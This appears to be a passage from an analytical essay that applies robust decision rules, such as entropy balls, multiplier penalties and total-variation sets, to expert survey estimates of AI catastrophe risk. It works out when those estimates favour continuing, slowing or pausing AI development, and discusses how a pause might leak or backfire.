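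The ball of radius C contains every q for which D(q, p) is at most C. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2014) credits the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent with using such balls to choose robust acts. A radius of zero gives ordinary expected utility, and a large enough radius gives Wald's rule. Hansen and Sargent point out in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* that preferences based on a ball satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, so the maxmin rule and the switch points apply here unchanged.

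There is no simple formula for the top of the ball, but trial and error finds it quickly because D rises steadily as q increases above p. For a reference estimate of 5% and a radius of 0.1 nats, trying 15% gives 0.070 nats, 20% gives 0.140 and 17.5% gives 0.103, and the top of the ball is 17.3%. The ball extends down to zero, which is 0.051 nats from 5%.

### Median or mean as the centre

With the same radius of 0.1, the survey's median leads to slowing and its mean leads to a pause.

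| Reference estimate (general wording) | p-max at radius 0.1 | Verdict at radius 0.1 | Radius at which slowing becomes pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 median, 5% | 17.3% | Slow | 0.324 |
| 2023 mean, 16.2% | 34.6% | Pause | 0.059 |
| 2024 median, 10% | 25.7% | Slow | 0.154 |
| 2024 mean, 18.3% | 37.3% | Pause | 0.040 |

Around the 2023 median, slowing has a worst-case loss of 0.55 and pausing has one of 0.74. Around the mean, the losses are 0.89 for slowing and 0.82 for pausing, so pausing is slightly better. No ball around any of the four averages leads to continuing, because all four are already above 2.5%.

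In other groups, the choice between mean and median hardly matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to the audience of an event at Harvard. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5% and their median fell in the 40% to 60% band, so a ball of any size around either would lead to a pause.

The median has the advantage that careless answers barely affect it. But it also doesn't reflect how high the high answers are, so anyone who centres a ball on it has to account for that when choosing the radius.

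The mean fits the rest of the calculation better. Expected losses are linear in the probability of catastrophe, so the loss at the mean equals the average of the losses that the respondents' answers imply. The mean also minimises the average relative entropy from the answers, D(answer, centre), so 16.2% is the right centre for anyone who measures distance this way and wants to stay close to the respondents. This doesn't make 16.2% a better estimate of the risk, since framing can inflate the mean as well.

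### Where a radius could come from

For a single yes-or-no event, each radius corresponds to one value of p-max until p-max reaches 100%, so picking a radius because it feels right is no better than picking p-max directly. Using a ball helps only if there is an independent basis for choosing the radius.

Hansen and Sargent choose the radius using the detection-error probability, which QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online lecture on asset prices, explains in detail. A statistician uses a likelihood-ratio test to decide whether a sample of data came from the reference model or from the worst model in the ball. The detection-error probability is the average of two error rates, the rate of choosing the worst-case model when the reference is right and the rate of choosing the reference when the worst-case model is right. If it is near 50%, the models are hard to tell apart from the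 data, and it is reasonable to worry about the worse one. If it is near zero, the test would almost always reject the worse model if it were wrong. The decision-maker picks an acceptable detection-error probability and calculates the radius that produces it. *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering*, by Hansen, Sargent and Wang, uses this method to limit the single parameter that controls the preference for robustness in its model of saving.

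The lecture uses 235 quarters of American consumption data. In its model, the worst case lowers only average growth, and an error rate of 10% then corresponds to about 0.014 nats per quarter. A sample four times as long would cut that figure by three-fourths, so the figure depends mostly on the amount of data.

There are no data on AI catastrophe with which to test the reference estimate against alternatives. Without data, the test is a guess, with an error rate of 50% whether the alternative is a 6% or a 100% risk. No alternative can be ruled out, so the ball expands to include certain catastrophe, and the maxmin verdict is to pause. Telling a 5% risk from a 30% risk with an error rate below 10% would require results from 13 independent worlds that had each developed advanced AI.

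In a variant of this method, *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing* derives the radius from the error rates of a test that someone might carry out in the future. For AI, the test could count serious incidents over the next few years. But experts would first have to say how many incidents to expect if the risk is 5% and how many if it is 30%. The radius would depend on their answers, which would themselves be matters of opinion.

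The radius can also be set from the spread of the survey's answers. To reach 20%, the likely upper quartile in 2023, a ball needs a radius of about 0.14 around the median or 0.005 around the mean. Both balls lead to slowing, but only because the calculation is circular. It fixes p-max at the upper quartile and then finds the radius that produces it. A ball of radius 0.14 around the mean reaches 38%.

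A less circular way to set the radius is to use the average distance between the answers and the centre. Relative entropy for a yes-or-no event is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities. The answers' standard deviation is 23 percentage points, so their average distance from the mean is at least 2 × 0.23², or 0.106 nats. A ball of that radius around the mean reaches 35%, which leads to a pause. The average distance from the median is larger, about 0.27 nats on the smooth curve fitted earlier, but a ball of that radius around the median of 5% reaches only about 27%, which leads to slowing.

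A weaker requirement is that a ball around the median or the mean should include the other. Around the median, this takes a radius of 0.085, and p-max then equals the mean, so the verdict is to slow. Around the mean, it takes a radius of 0.060, which raises p-max to 30.2%, just high enough for the verdict to be to pause.

In *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, a reply to Watson and Holmes, Robert and Rousseau (2016) doubt that there is any general method for choosing the radius. They find these balls too abstract for anyone to set it by intuition, and expect people will have to choose it case by case. They also warn that with a large data set, a ball of fixed radius can give a false impression of robustness. In the AI Impacts survey, for example, the standard error of the mean is 0.63 points. If we draw a ball of radius 0.1 around the bell curve that describes this sampling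 error, the worst case raises the mean by only √(2 × 0.1) standard errors, or 0.28 points. That makes p-max 16.5% and the verdict slowing. Like the confidence interval for the mean, this ball allows only for sampling error. A ball of the same radius around the probability of catastrophe gives a p-max of 34.6%.

Hansen and Sargent suggest studying how the worst case changes as the robustness parameters vary, and a government could do the same with the radius. It would then report that the maxmin verdict changes from slowing to pausing at a radius of 0.32 nats around the median and 0.059 nats around the mean. It could calculate both figures without choosing a radius, but it would still have to judge whether 0.32 nats is a large divergence.

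### Counting in percentage points

Total variation is easier to judge. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) uses it to define a credal set as all the distributions within a distance d of a reference. With several possible outcomes that set has many corners, but for a yes-or-no event the distance is just |q − p|, so the ball adds a fixed number of percentage points:

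p-max = p + d, up to a maximum of 100%

The verdict changes from slowing to pausing when the radius d exceeds 25 points around the median or 13.8 points around the mean. A radius of 10 points gives upper bounds of 15% and 26.2%, and the verdict is to slow in both cases. A radius of 15 points gives upper bounds of 20% around the median, where the verdict is still to slow, and 31.2% around the mean, where it is to pause.

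The choice of centre matters less with total variation than with relative entropy. To lead to a pause, the ball around the median has to be 1.8 times as large as the one around the mean if size is measured in percentage points, and 5.5 times as large if it is measured in nats. Relative entropy treats a given step as larger near zero: going from 5% to 15% is 0.070 nats, while going from 45% to 55% is 0.020. That is right if the reference estimate rests on many observations, since a long record with few accidents is strong evidence against a high accident rate. The survey's 5% rests on no such record. Total variation also partly meets Robert and Rousseau's suggestion to set limits on some quantity that people care about, since ministers can argue about whether researchers' median answer might be 25 points too low more easily than they can argue about a distance in nats.

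*Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) uses total variation for a related purpose, to measure how much uncertainty a credal set contains, and finds that it takes less computation than an entropy measure. With only two outcomes, both are trivial to compute, so the difference is no reason to prefer total variation here.

### A penalty instead of a boundary

A ball treats 17.2% as an open possibility and ignores 17.4%. Hansen and Sargent's other rule, known as multiplier preferences, avoids this by letting every probability count while charging for its distance from the reference estimate. In terms of losses, each act has the value

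V = max over q of [d + r × K × q − θ × D(q, p)]

Here d, r and K are the delay cost, residual share and catastrophe loss from the base case, and θ is the penalty per nat of divergence from p. The best act has the smallest V. When θ is very large, the penalty keeps the worst-case probability close to p, and the rule becomes ordinary expected utility. When θ is close to zero, the worst case is certain catastrophe.

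The maximum has an exact formula:

V = d + θ ln(1 − p + p × e^(rK/θ))

The table gives the results for θ = 1, along with the probability q at which each act reaches its maximum.

| Act | q from 5% | V from 5% | q from 16.2% | V from 16.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 99.9% | 7.01 | Almost 100% | 8.18 |
| Slow | 28.0% | 0.48 | 58.8% | 0.91 |
| Pause | 8.0% | 0.68 | 24.2% | 0.75 |

The median again leads to slowing and the mean to a pause. The verdict changes to a pause when θ falls below 0.62 for the median or 1.6 for the mean.

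Each act has its own worst case, so a single p-max no longer decides the verdict. Under continued development, catastrophe would be so damaging that the worst-case probability rises almost to certainty, despite the penalty for moving away from the reference estimate. A pause leaves little to lose, so its worst case stays near the reference estimate. This counts heavily against continuing. At θ = 1, continuing is best only if the reference estimate is below about 0.001%, whereas maxmin with a single estimate would allow continuing at anything up to 2.5%. A government could choose θ = 1 because it seems moderate when comparing slowing with pausing, and not notice that it had practically ruled out continuing.

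For any one act, some ball has the same worst case as a given penalty, but *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) notes that the two rules can rank a set of options differently. In the table's 5% column, the matching radius is about 3 nats for continuing, 0.28 for slowing and 0.008 for pausing, so no single ball matches the penalty for all three acts.

The penalty rule also violates certainty-independence, the axiom that Gilboa and Schmeidler kept. Hansen and Sargent describe the weaker axiom that replaces it. If two options are each mixed with the same sure outcome, changing that outcome must not reverse the preference between the mixtures as long as the odds stay the same. The scale of the decision therefore matters, as it does in Hill's model. Doubling every loss while θ stays at 1 has the same effect on the ranking as halving θ. With the 5% estimate, that changes the verdict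 from slowing to pausing.

The penalty θ is no easier to choose than a radius. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, shows how to infer it from people's choices. A government's past decisions about, say, nuclear safety might reveal how much it fears that its estimates are wrong. But θ is measured in units of payoff, so applying the inferred value to AI would require stating the whole benefit of AI in the same units as the benefits of a power station.

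*Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) combines the two rules by excluding some distributions and penalising the rest by relative entropy. With the 5% estimate and θ = 0.5, the plain penalty rule leads to a pause. If the government first excludes every probability above 30%, the choice is to slow, with a value of 0.64 against 0.69. But the government must then justify the 30% cut-off, just as it would have to justify the cut in a trimmed set.

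### The shape of the disagreement

The main criticism of balls is that they discard most of what a survey finds. If everyone answers 16.2%, the mean is the same as if 16.2% of people were certain of catastrophe and the rest were certain of safety, so a ball of fixed radius around the mean gives the same verdict in both cases. This matters if, as *The Economics of p(doom)* reports, AI experts fall into two camps, because the average may be a number that hardly anyone in either camp believes.

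Defenders of the ball can reply that it needs only one defensible estimate. Nobody has to decide which respondents are serious, and a single extreme answer can't determine the verdict as it can with a hull. The estimate doesn't have to come from a survey of researchers. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives two candidates for the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, about 3% from the forecasting site Metaculus (as of March 2026) and about 10% from the philosopher Toby Ord. With a radius of 0.1, p-max is 13.3% around the first and 25.7% around the second, and the verdict is to slow in both cases.

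This is a good reply about the centre, but it doesn't help with the radius. Without data on catastrophes, the spread of opinion is the main evidence of how wrong one estimate might be. Anyone who uses that spread to set the radius has to return to the survey and decide whose answers count.

Drawing the ball around the respondents' weights instead of around the probability keeps the shape. Hansen and Sargent treat a similar case, in which a decision-maker trusts each of several models but not the weights on them. If each respondent counts as a model, equal weights give the mean of 16.2%, and the ball contains every set of weights within 0.1 nats of equal ones. The worst set gives someone who answered 100% about five times the weight of someone who answered 0%. On the smooth curve, p-max is then about 28% and the verdict is to slow. The verdict changes to a pause at a radius of about 0.14,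 compared with 0.059 for the ordinary ball around the mean.

This version gives different results for the two invented surveys. When everyone answers 16.2%, reweighting the answers has no effect, so p-max stays at 16.2%. If instead some respondents are certain of catastrophe and the rest are certain of safety, p-max is 34.6%, the same as for the ordinary ball. But this version requires all the individual answers, which gives up the ball's main advantage, and it treats agreement among researchers as knowledge.

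## The verdicts side by side

Most of the calculations so far use one wording of one survey. The table extends them to other groups and gives each set's p-max, followed by its base-case verdict. The first four sets, from left to right, are nested around the median. The 95% intervals cover sampling error in a group's average, which is the median for the tournament and the mean for everyone else. The balls are centered on the median and have a radius of 0.1 nats. A cell is blank if the published summaries don't give p-max.

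| Group | Median only | Middle half | Middle 90% | Hull | 95% interval | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers 2023, general wording | 5%, slow | 19–24%, slow | 70%, pause | 100%, pause | 17.4%, slow | 17.3%, slow |
| AI researchers 2023, loss of control | 10%, slow | 29–39%, slow or pause | At least 33%, pause | At least 54%, pause | 21.4%, slow | 25.7%, slow |
| AI researchers 2024, general wording | 10%, slow | | | | | 25.7%, slow |
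| Tournament, superforecasters | 0.38%, continue | | | | 0.75%, continue | 5.6%, slow |
| Tournament, AI experts | 3%, slow | | | | 10%, slow | 13.3%, slow |
| Tournament, everyone pooled | About 1%, continue | | 37%, pause | 92%, pause | | About 8%, slow |
| Safety leaders 2026 | 25%, slow | 50%, pause | 70–95%, pause | 95%, pause | 40.3%, pause | 45.7%, pause |
| Expert panel 2026, rapid progress (death of at least 10% of humanity) | 10%, slow | | | | | 25.7%, slow |

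### Where the new figures come from

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the question in its general wording and compared their answers with those of the 1,321 researchers. The researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%. The top of the middle 90% was also roughly 70% on the smooth curve fitted earlier.

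For the loss-of-control wording, the mean and standard deviation give a lower limit. The average squared answer is 26² + 19.4², or about 1,052. Suppose the top of the middle 90% is t. The lower half of the answers are at most 10% and add at most 50 to that average, the next 45% of answers are at most t, and the top 5% are at most 100% and add at most 500. Therefore

50 + 0.45t² + 500 ≥ 1,052

and t is at least 33%, which is enough for a pause.

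The pooled tournament figures cover all the forecasters, including the experts on nuclear and biological risk. They come from the same informal calculation as the provisional 37%. That calculation also gives a median risk of 0.0129% a year and a maximum of 3.19% a year, which compound to about 1% and 92% over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100.

Nine of the 59 safety leaders answered 70% or more, so removing the three highest answers still leaves a p-max of at least 70%. They were asked about human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, without AI being named as the cause, so some of the risk they reported may come from other sources. If other sources accounted for more than 20 of the 50 percentage points at the upper end of the middle half of answers, the verdict for the middle half would be to slow development.

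The middle-half entry for 2024 is blank because Portfolio reports the share of high answers only for the three wordings combined. The upper quartile across all three is probably 25%, which would make the verdict "slow".

### Who answered

If we use only the median, the verdict depends on the group. It is to continue for the superforecasters and to slow for the safety leaders, whose median is 66 times as high. With the middle 90% or the hull, the verdict is to pause for every group with figures. Each of these groups includes people with very high estimates, so a set that extends high enough gives the same verdict for all of them.

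The groups also answered different questions, so not all of the variation comes from who they were. AI Impacts assigned its wordings at random, so the difference between its two 2023 rows comes from the wording. For the loss-of-control wording, the top of the middle half is probably 30%, the probability at which slowing and pausing are equally good. If it is 29%, slowing is better by 0.015, and if it is 39%, pausing is better by 0.135. A government could get a different verdict from the same population of researchers by naming the cause of the catastrophe in the question.

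The superforecasters' median risk of 0.38% covers extinction alone and falls below the 2.5% switch point, which gives the verdict "continue". The verdict would change to "slow" if they thought extinction or permanent disempowerment was at least 6.6 times as likely as extinction alone. They also more than quadrupled their forecasts when they assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Neither adjustment clearly reaches the switch point by itself, but the two together easily could, so "continue" is a weaker verdict than the gap between 0.38% and 2.5% suggests.

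The Harvard audience's much higher answers also have several causes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to self-selection, but the audience also answered more than two years later, chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and read a question with an added parenthesis about "unimpeded" development.

Pooling the groups still requires a choice between them. More than half of the tournament's forecasters were superforecasters, which is why the pooled median is so low. The top 5% of answers came from about eight people. If the organisers had recruited twice as many AI experts and half as many superforecasters, both the pooled median and the 95th percentile would probably have been higher, even if nobody had changed their mind.

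### How the set is built

For the pooled tournament, the verdict is to continue under the median, slow under the ball around that median, and pause under the middle 90%. The verdict differs between the median and the middle 90% in all four rows that have figures for both.

On these figures, how an analyst builds the set of probabilities changes the verdict more reliably than the choice of group does, partly because the methods range from using a single number to including every answer collected. The choice of group matters more for an analyst who has already decided to stay close to the median, but hardly at all for one who has decided to include the top tenth of answers.

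In every row with a known spread of answers, the verdict changes from one column to another. The AI experts and the expert panel lead to slowing in every cell that has a figure, but their blank cells are in the columns that usually lead to a pause. The AI experts' median of 3% is also barely above the first switch point.

The more robust result is that the verdict is never to continue for AI researchers or safety leaders. Continuing is the verdict only in the tournament, for the superforecasters and for all participants pooled. This result depends on the base-case payoffs, including the assumption that slowing removes most of the risk.

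Many researchers would not draw that conclusion from their own answers. AI Impacts asked what rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. In 2024 the shares were 34%, 29% and 34%, according to Portfolio, although support for a "much slower" rate had risen from 5% to 9%. Yet at least half of the answers to the general wording in 2023 were 5% or higher, which is enough to favour slowing in the base case. Some researchers probably expect a larger loss from delay or a smaller reduction in risk than in the base case. Others may never have compared their answers to the two questions.

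A verdict can be stable without being well supported. The language models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%. The median, the middle 90% and a ball of radius 0.1 around the median would all lead to slowing. But Kauk thinks the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, since they may echo published expert polls and other training data. 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. If a group's members copy the same figure, its sets will be narrow and its verdict stable, even if the figure is wrong.

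### Why one radius cannot treat groups equally

Using the same radius for every group looks fair, but a ball of radius 0.1 allows for very different errors in different estimates.

| Group | Median | p-max at radius 0.1 | Multiple of the median | Points added | Radius at which slowing becomes pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 5.6% | 14.7 | 5.2 | 1.06 |
| AI experts | 3% | 13.3% | 4.4 | 10.3 | 0.46 |
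| AI researchers 2023, general wording | 5% | 17.3% | 3.5 | 12.3 | 0.32 |
| AI researchers 2023, loss of control | 10% | 25.7% | 2.6 | 15.7 | 0.15 |
| Safety leaders | 25% | 45.7% | 1.8 | 20.7 | 0.006 |

The ball includes probabilities up to almost 15 times the superforecasters' estimate, but less than twice the safety leaders' estimate. In percentage points, however, the safety leaders' margin is four times as wide as the superforecasters'. Superforecasters could object to the first comparison, and safety leaders to the second.

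Equal radii would be fair if all the estimates rested on equally long records of observations, but there are no such records. Giving the estimates the same radius assumes that all the groups are equally reliable on that scale, and much of the disagreement is about how reliable each group is.

The choice of scale also affects how different the superforecasters and AI experts appear. To reach a pause, the ball around the superforecasters' median has to be 2.3 times as large as the one around the AI experts' median when measured in nats, but only 1.1 times as large in percentage points, because the medians of 0.38% and 3% are both far from the 30% needed for a pause.

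Setting each group's radius from the spread of its answers would account for differences between groups, but it would again require the individual answers.

Still, the verdicts in the ball column don't depend on the radius being exactly 0.1. The superforecasters' verdict changes from continuing to slowing at a radius of 0.026. From that radius up to 0.15, the verdict is to slow for every group in the master table except the safety leaders. This agreement is useful to someone who already thinks a radius in that range is reasonable for every group, but it gives no reason to think so.

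### Checking a verdict

Anyone who reads that a survey supports continuing, slowing or pausing can ask what p-max is, which respondent or rule determined it, and how far it is from the nearest switch point.

If a respondent set p-max, the next question is how many others gave answers that would lead to the same verdict. The hull of the 2023 general wording reaches 100%, which might be one person's opinion. But the middle 90% reaches 70%, so about 66 people answered 70% or more, and removing any one of them would not change the verdict from a pause. If a rule set p-max, whoever presents the verdict should say how far the rule's setting could move before the verdict changed. For the superforecasters' ball, the radius would have to fall from 0.1 to 0.026.

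A percentage point matters more near the first switch point than near the second. Each point above 2.5% adds 0.08 to slowing's advantage over continuing, while each point above 30% adds only 0.015 to pausing's advantage over slowing. The last column of the table therefore gives the best act's advantage over the next best in losses rather than percentage points, assuming p-max is the true probability.

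| Set and verdict | p-max | What set it | Distance from the nearest switch point | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers 2023, general wording, hull: pause | 100% | The highest answer | 70 points above 30% | 1.05 |
| Safety leaders, middle half: pause | 50% | The upper quartile of 59 answers | 20 points above 30% | 0.30 |
| Superforecasters, ball: slow | 5.6% | The radius of 0.1 | 3.1 points above 2.5% | 0.25 |
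| AI experts, median only: slow | 3% | The middle answer of about 29 | 0.5 points above 2.5% | 0.04 |
| AI researchers 2023, loss of control, middle half: tie | Probably 30% | The 496th of 661 answers | None | 0 |

The safety leaders' pause and the superforecasters' slowdown have similar advantages, although the safety leaders' p-max is 20 points from its switch point and the superforecasters' is only about 3. The AI experts' verdict would change if their median were 2% instead of 3%, and 2% is well within the median's 95% interval. In the loss-of-control row, a single respondent near the upper quartile could determine whether the verdict is to slow or pause, but the two acts have the same expected loss at 30%.

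## When slowing or pausing might not reduce the risk

Every verdict so far assumes that slowing leaves 20% of the risk and pausing leaves 5%. The 20% comes from two scenarios that don't measure a deliberate slowdown, and the 5% is a guess. A government that is unsure of the probability of catastrophe has at least as much reason to be unsure of these percentages. If it allows a range for them too, maxmin can favour continuing however dangerous AI might be, because maxmin judges each option by its worst case.

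### Doubting the remedy

Suppose the credal set includes the possibility that slowing does nothing, so the residual share can be as high as 1. The worst loss is then 0.2 + p-max × K from slowing and p-max × K from continuing. Continuing is better by 0.2 whether p-max is 5% (0.5 against 0.7) or 90% (9.0 against 9.2). If pausing might also do nothing, its worst loss is even higher, at 0.65 + p-max × K.

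This is a strange result for a rule that people choose because it is cautious. It arises because continuing leaves the whole risk by definition, while the residual share for slowing and pausing is uncertain and maxmin uses its worst value. At a p-max of 20%, maxmin counts the extra 0.2 that a government loses if it slows in vain, but not the 1.4 that it gains if slowing works as well as in the base case.

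Milder doubts need not reverse the verdict. If R is the highest residual share that the set allows for an act, slowing beats continuing when 0.2 + R-slow × p-max × K is less than p-max × K, or

R-slow < 1 − 0.2 / (p-max × K)

The same steps for pausing against slowing give

R-pause < R-slow − 0.45 / (p-max × K)

The table applies both conditions. The third column restates the second condition as a chance that slowing fails completely, assuming it otherwise leaves 20% of the risk. The last column keeps the share of the risk that remains after slowing at 20%.

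| p-max | Slowing beats continuing if R-slow is below | Same limit as a chance of failure | Pausing beats slowing if R-pause is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60 | 50% | Never |
| 10% | 0.80 | 75% | Never |
| 20% | 0.90 | 87.5% | Never |
| 50% | 0.96 | 95% | 0.11 |
| 100% | 0.98 | 97.5% | 0.155 |

At a p-max of 20%, a government can prefer slowing even if it thinks slowing will probably fail to reduce the risk. This holds as long as the chance of failure is below 87.5% under every probability in its set.

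Pausing has a much smaller margin for error. Even at a p-max of 100%, pausing loses to slowing if it might leave 16% of the risk. The pause verdicts for AI researchers and safety leaders therefore depend heavily on the guess that pausing leaves 5% of the risk, unless slowing is in doubt as well. If slowing might not reduce the risk at all but pausing reliably leaves 5% of it, the choice is between continuing and pausing, and pausing wins when p-max is above 6.8%.

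A rate of safety progress gives both shares at once. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, as in Bostrom's example, a two-year slowdown leaves 81% of it and a ten-year pause leaves 35%. With the base-case delay costs, slowing then beats continuing only above 10.5%, but pausing already beats continuing above 10.0%, so slowing is never the best act. The AI researchers' 2023 median of 5% leads to continuing and their upper quartile of about 20% leads to a pause. The finding that their answers never favour continuing therefore depends on how fast safety improves. (A chance that the pause never ends would lower its residual share, and pausing would start to win below 10%.)

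### Whose doubts go with whose fears

So far, we have always paired the worst residual share with the highest probability of catastrophe, but these two numbers may come from different respondents. For example, respondent A puts the risk at 30% and thinks that slowing would leave 20% of that risk and pausing would leave 5% of it. Respondent B puts the risk at 5% and thinks that neither would reduce it.

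| Act | Loss for A | Loss for B | Worst loss, each view kept whole | Worst loss, free combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Slow | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Pause | 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 3.65 |

If an analyst combines the ranges freely, the set includes A's 30% paired with B's belief that neither slowing nor pausing reduces the risk, and the verdict is to continue. If the analyst keeps each view's estimates together, the verdict is to slow. Adding mixtures of the two views doesn't change that verdict, because each act's loss under a mixture lies between its loss under A and its loss under B.

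Keeping each view whole seems right when both numbers are available. A expects a 6% risk after slowing and B expects 5%, so they agree that the risk would be at most 6%. Free combination allows a risk of 30%, which neither of them believes. Under the unanimity argument for hulls, the group's probabilities must stay within the hull of its members' views, which excludes 30%.

The argument for free combination is that analysts often don't have both estimates from the same respondents. AI Impacts asked about the risk but not about the effect of slowing, and the ratio behind the base case's 20% comes from a different group. With only two separate ranges, an analyst cannot rule out a respondent who is both very worried and convinced that nothing helps. That is a good reason to allow for such a respondent, but it would be better to find out whether anyone holds both views.

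A survey could do this without mentioning residual shares by asking each person for the probability of catastrophe if development continues, if it slows and if it pauses. Dividing the delay costs by K puts the maxmin comparison in percentage points. Slowing beats continuing if the highest probability anyone gives for slowing is more than 2 points below the highest for continuing. Pausing beats slowing if the highest probability for pausing is more than 4.5 points below the highest for slowing.

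Asking for the probabilities directly also avoids an error that can arise even with one person's answers. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to make safe. If it is hard, she puts the risk at 38% and thinks slowing cannot reduce it. If it is easy, she puts the risk at 2% and thinks slowing would cut it to 0.2%. Her overall risk is then 20% if development continues and 19.1% if it slows, a reduction of less than 1 point, so by her own estimates slowing isn't worth the delay. But if she were asked in a survey what share of the risk would remain after slowing, she might average 100% and 10% and answer 55%. Applying that share to her 20% risk would make slowing look clearly worthwhile.

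Group medians can mislead in a similar way. Suppose one of three panel members puts the risk at 2% whether AI progress is slow or rapid, another puts it at 10% either way, and the third puts it at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The medians are 2% and 10%, the same as the expert panel's, yet two of the three think speed makes no difference. Each person's ratio of slow-progress risk to rapid-progress risk would therefore be more useful here than the ratio of the medians. The Forecasting Research Institute already calculates a different ratio for each respondent, AI's share of all catastrophic risk, which has a median of 67% if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

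Keeping views whole still lets one extreme respondent decide the verdict, as the hull does. If A and B are joined by someone who puts the risk at 95% and thinks that nothing helps, the worst losses become 9.5 from continuing, 9.7 from slowing and 10.15 from pausing, so the verdict is to continue. If the added respondent instead thinks that slowing leaves 95% of the risk but pausing leaves only 5%, the worst losses are 9.5, about 9.2 and 1.15, and the verdict is to pause. Both respondents put the risk at 95% and differ only in how much they think slowing or pausing would reduce it.

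### Useless time and leaky pauses

A delay can fail because the extra time does little for safety, or because somebody keeps developing AI anyway. The distinction matters most for a permanent ban. If the ban holds, nobody builds the dangerous system, even if safety research makes no progress. The ban gives up the whole benefit of AI, a loss of 1, but this is still better than continuing when p-max is above 10%. Similarly, in Bostrom's model, the best choice is never to launch if the risk is extremely high and safety barely improves. So a fatalist who rejects even a ban has to doubt that it can be enforced.

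Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work could move underground, to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states. An exemption for national security could push it into the military, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety work. Parties to an international agreement could cheat. In all these cases the pause changes who builds the system, and the residual share could even exceed 1.

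A simple calculation shows how much leakage a pause can tolerate. Suppose a pause leaves 5% of the risk if it holds, but there is a chance u that a careless rival builds the system first, at twice the usual risk. The residual share is

R = 2u + 0.05(1 − u)

At a p-max of 20%, the pause is better than continuing only if u is below 32%. If u is above 49%, R is above 1 and the pause makes catastrophe more likely. The doubling is an assumption, but it illustrates why people who agree about the danger of AI can disagree about a pause by one company or country.

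Advocates of a halt answer that it should cover the rivals too. Bostrom writes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI and the computing infrastructure behind it. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts almost certain doom from superintelligence. Amodei's call for a slower pace also depends on other companies. Insider.gr reports that he wants independent third parties to take part in evaluating models, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has told staff he is open to slowing the company's development. That falls far short of an agreement that a competitor could verify.

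Bostrom thinks some kinds of pause are much less likely to backfire. A developer with a clear lead could use it up on extra precautions, and its pause would end by itself when a competitor caught up. But he puts the current lead at a few months at most, so a company would need its rivals' cooperation to slow down for a year or two this way. If American and Chinese projects were level, both sides could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

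Longer and wider halts are harder to enforce. Bostrom warns that strict global control might lead towards totalitarianism, while loose control would leave AI to the states and covert programmes that ignore it. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 17 of 25 leading researchers interviewed in August and September 2025 expected companies or governments to keep systems with advanced coding or research skills increasingly for internal use, out of public view. Rules about public releases would do little to slow such systems, so inspectors might have to look inside companies. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union restricts an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030, but a developer could go on training and using a system it was barred from releasing.

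A pause could also end in a sudden jump. If chips and algorithms keep improving while training stops, developers can then make years of progress at once, giving society no chance to get used to the intermediate systems. This is a bigger problem for pausing than for slowing. If the cost of computing halves every two and a half years, the same training run is 16 times cheaper after a ten-year pause, but only 1.7 times cheaper after two years. A slowdown also lets developers train and study the intermediate systems, only later. Yudkowsky and Soares would also ban research into better algorithms, which would make the jump smaller but require governments to police much more research.

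If everyone does stop, the result depends on what people do with the time. In its explanations, the expert panel stressed time for policy and society to adapt. Safety researchers may gain less from an early pause, because the burst of progress that Bostrom expects comes only once they have a finished system to study. He also fears that people would conclude that a premature pause had been pointless and refuse to stop again when it mattered. Lifland doubts that anyone is a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, which is a reason to want a halt of many years, but also to expect that a delay of one or two years would leave most of the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the longer wait and would use some of it to genetically engineer exceptionally intelligent people, who could then help build superintelligence safely.

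Bostrom calls the possible backfires "many and quite plausible" but doesn't give probabilities for them. These backfires justify including a residual share near or above 1 for a pause by one country without an agreement, but the case for doing so is much weaker for a verified halt by all the leading developers. The base case uses one residual share for every kind of pause, but a government would need a separate range for each kind it could bring about.

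### What respondents expect from a slower pace

AI Impacts' question about the preferred speed of progress over the next five years comes closest to asking researchers whether slowing helps. Grace and colleagues report that most of the 34.7% who preferred a slower pace in 2023 chose "somewhat slower" (29.9% of respondents) rather than "much slower" (4.8%). The 38.4% who preferred a faster pace were split between "somewhat faster" (22.8%) and "much faster" (15.6%).

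"Somewhat slower" could easily mean a slowdown of the kind considered here. At three-quarters of the current speed, five years would bring 3.75 years of progress, a delay of 1.25 years. Respondents were asked to assume an equal change in speed for all projects, so they had no need to worry about careless rivals catching up, but almost two-thirds still did not choose a slower pace.

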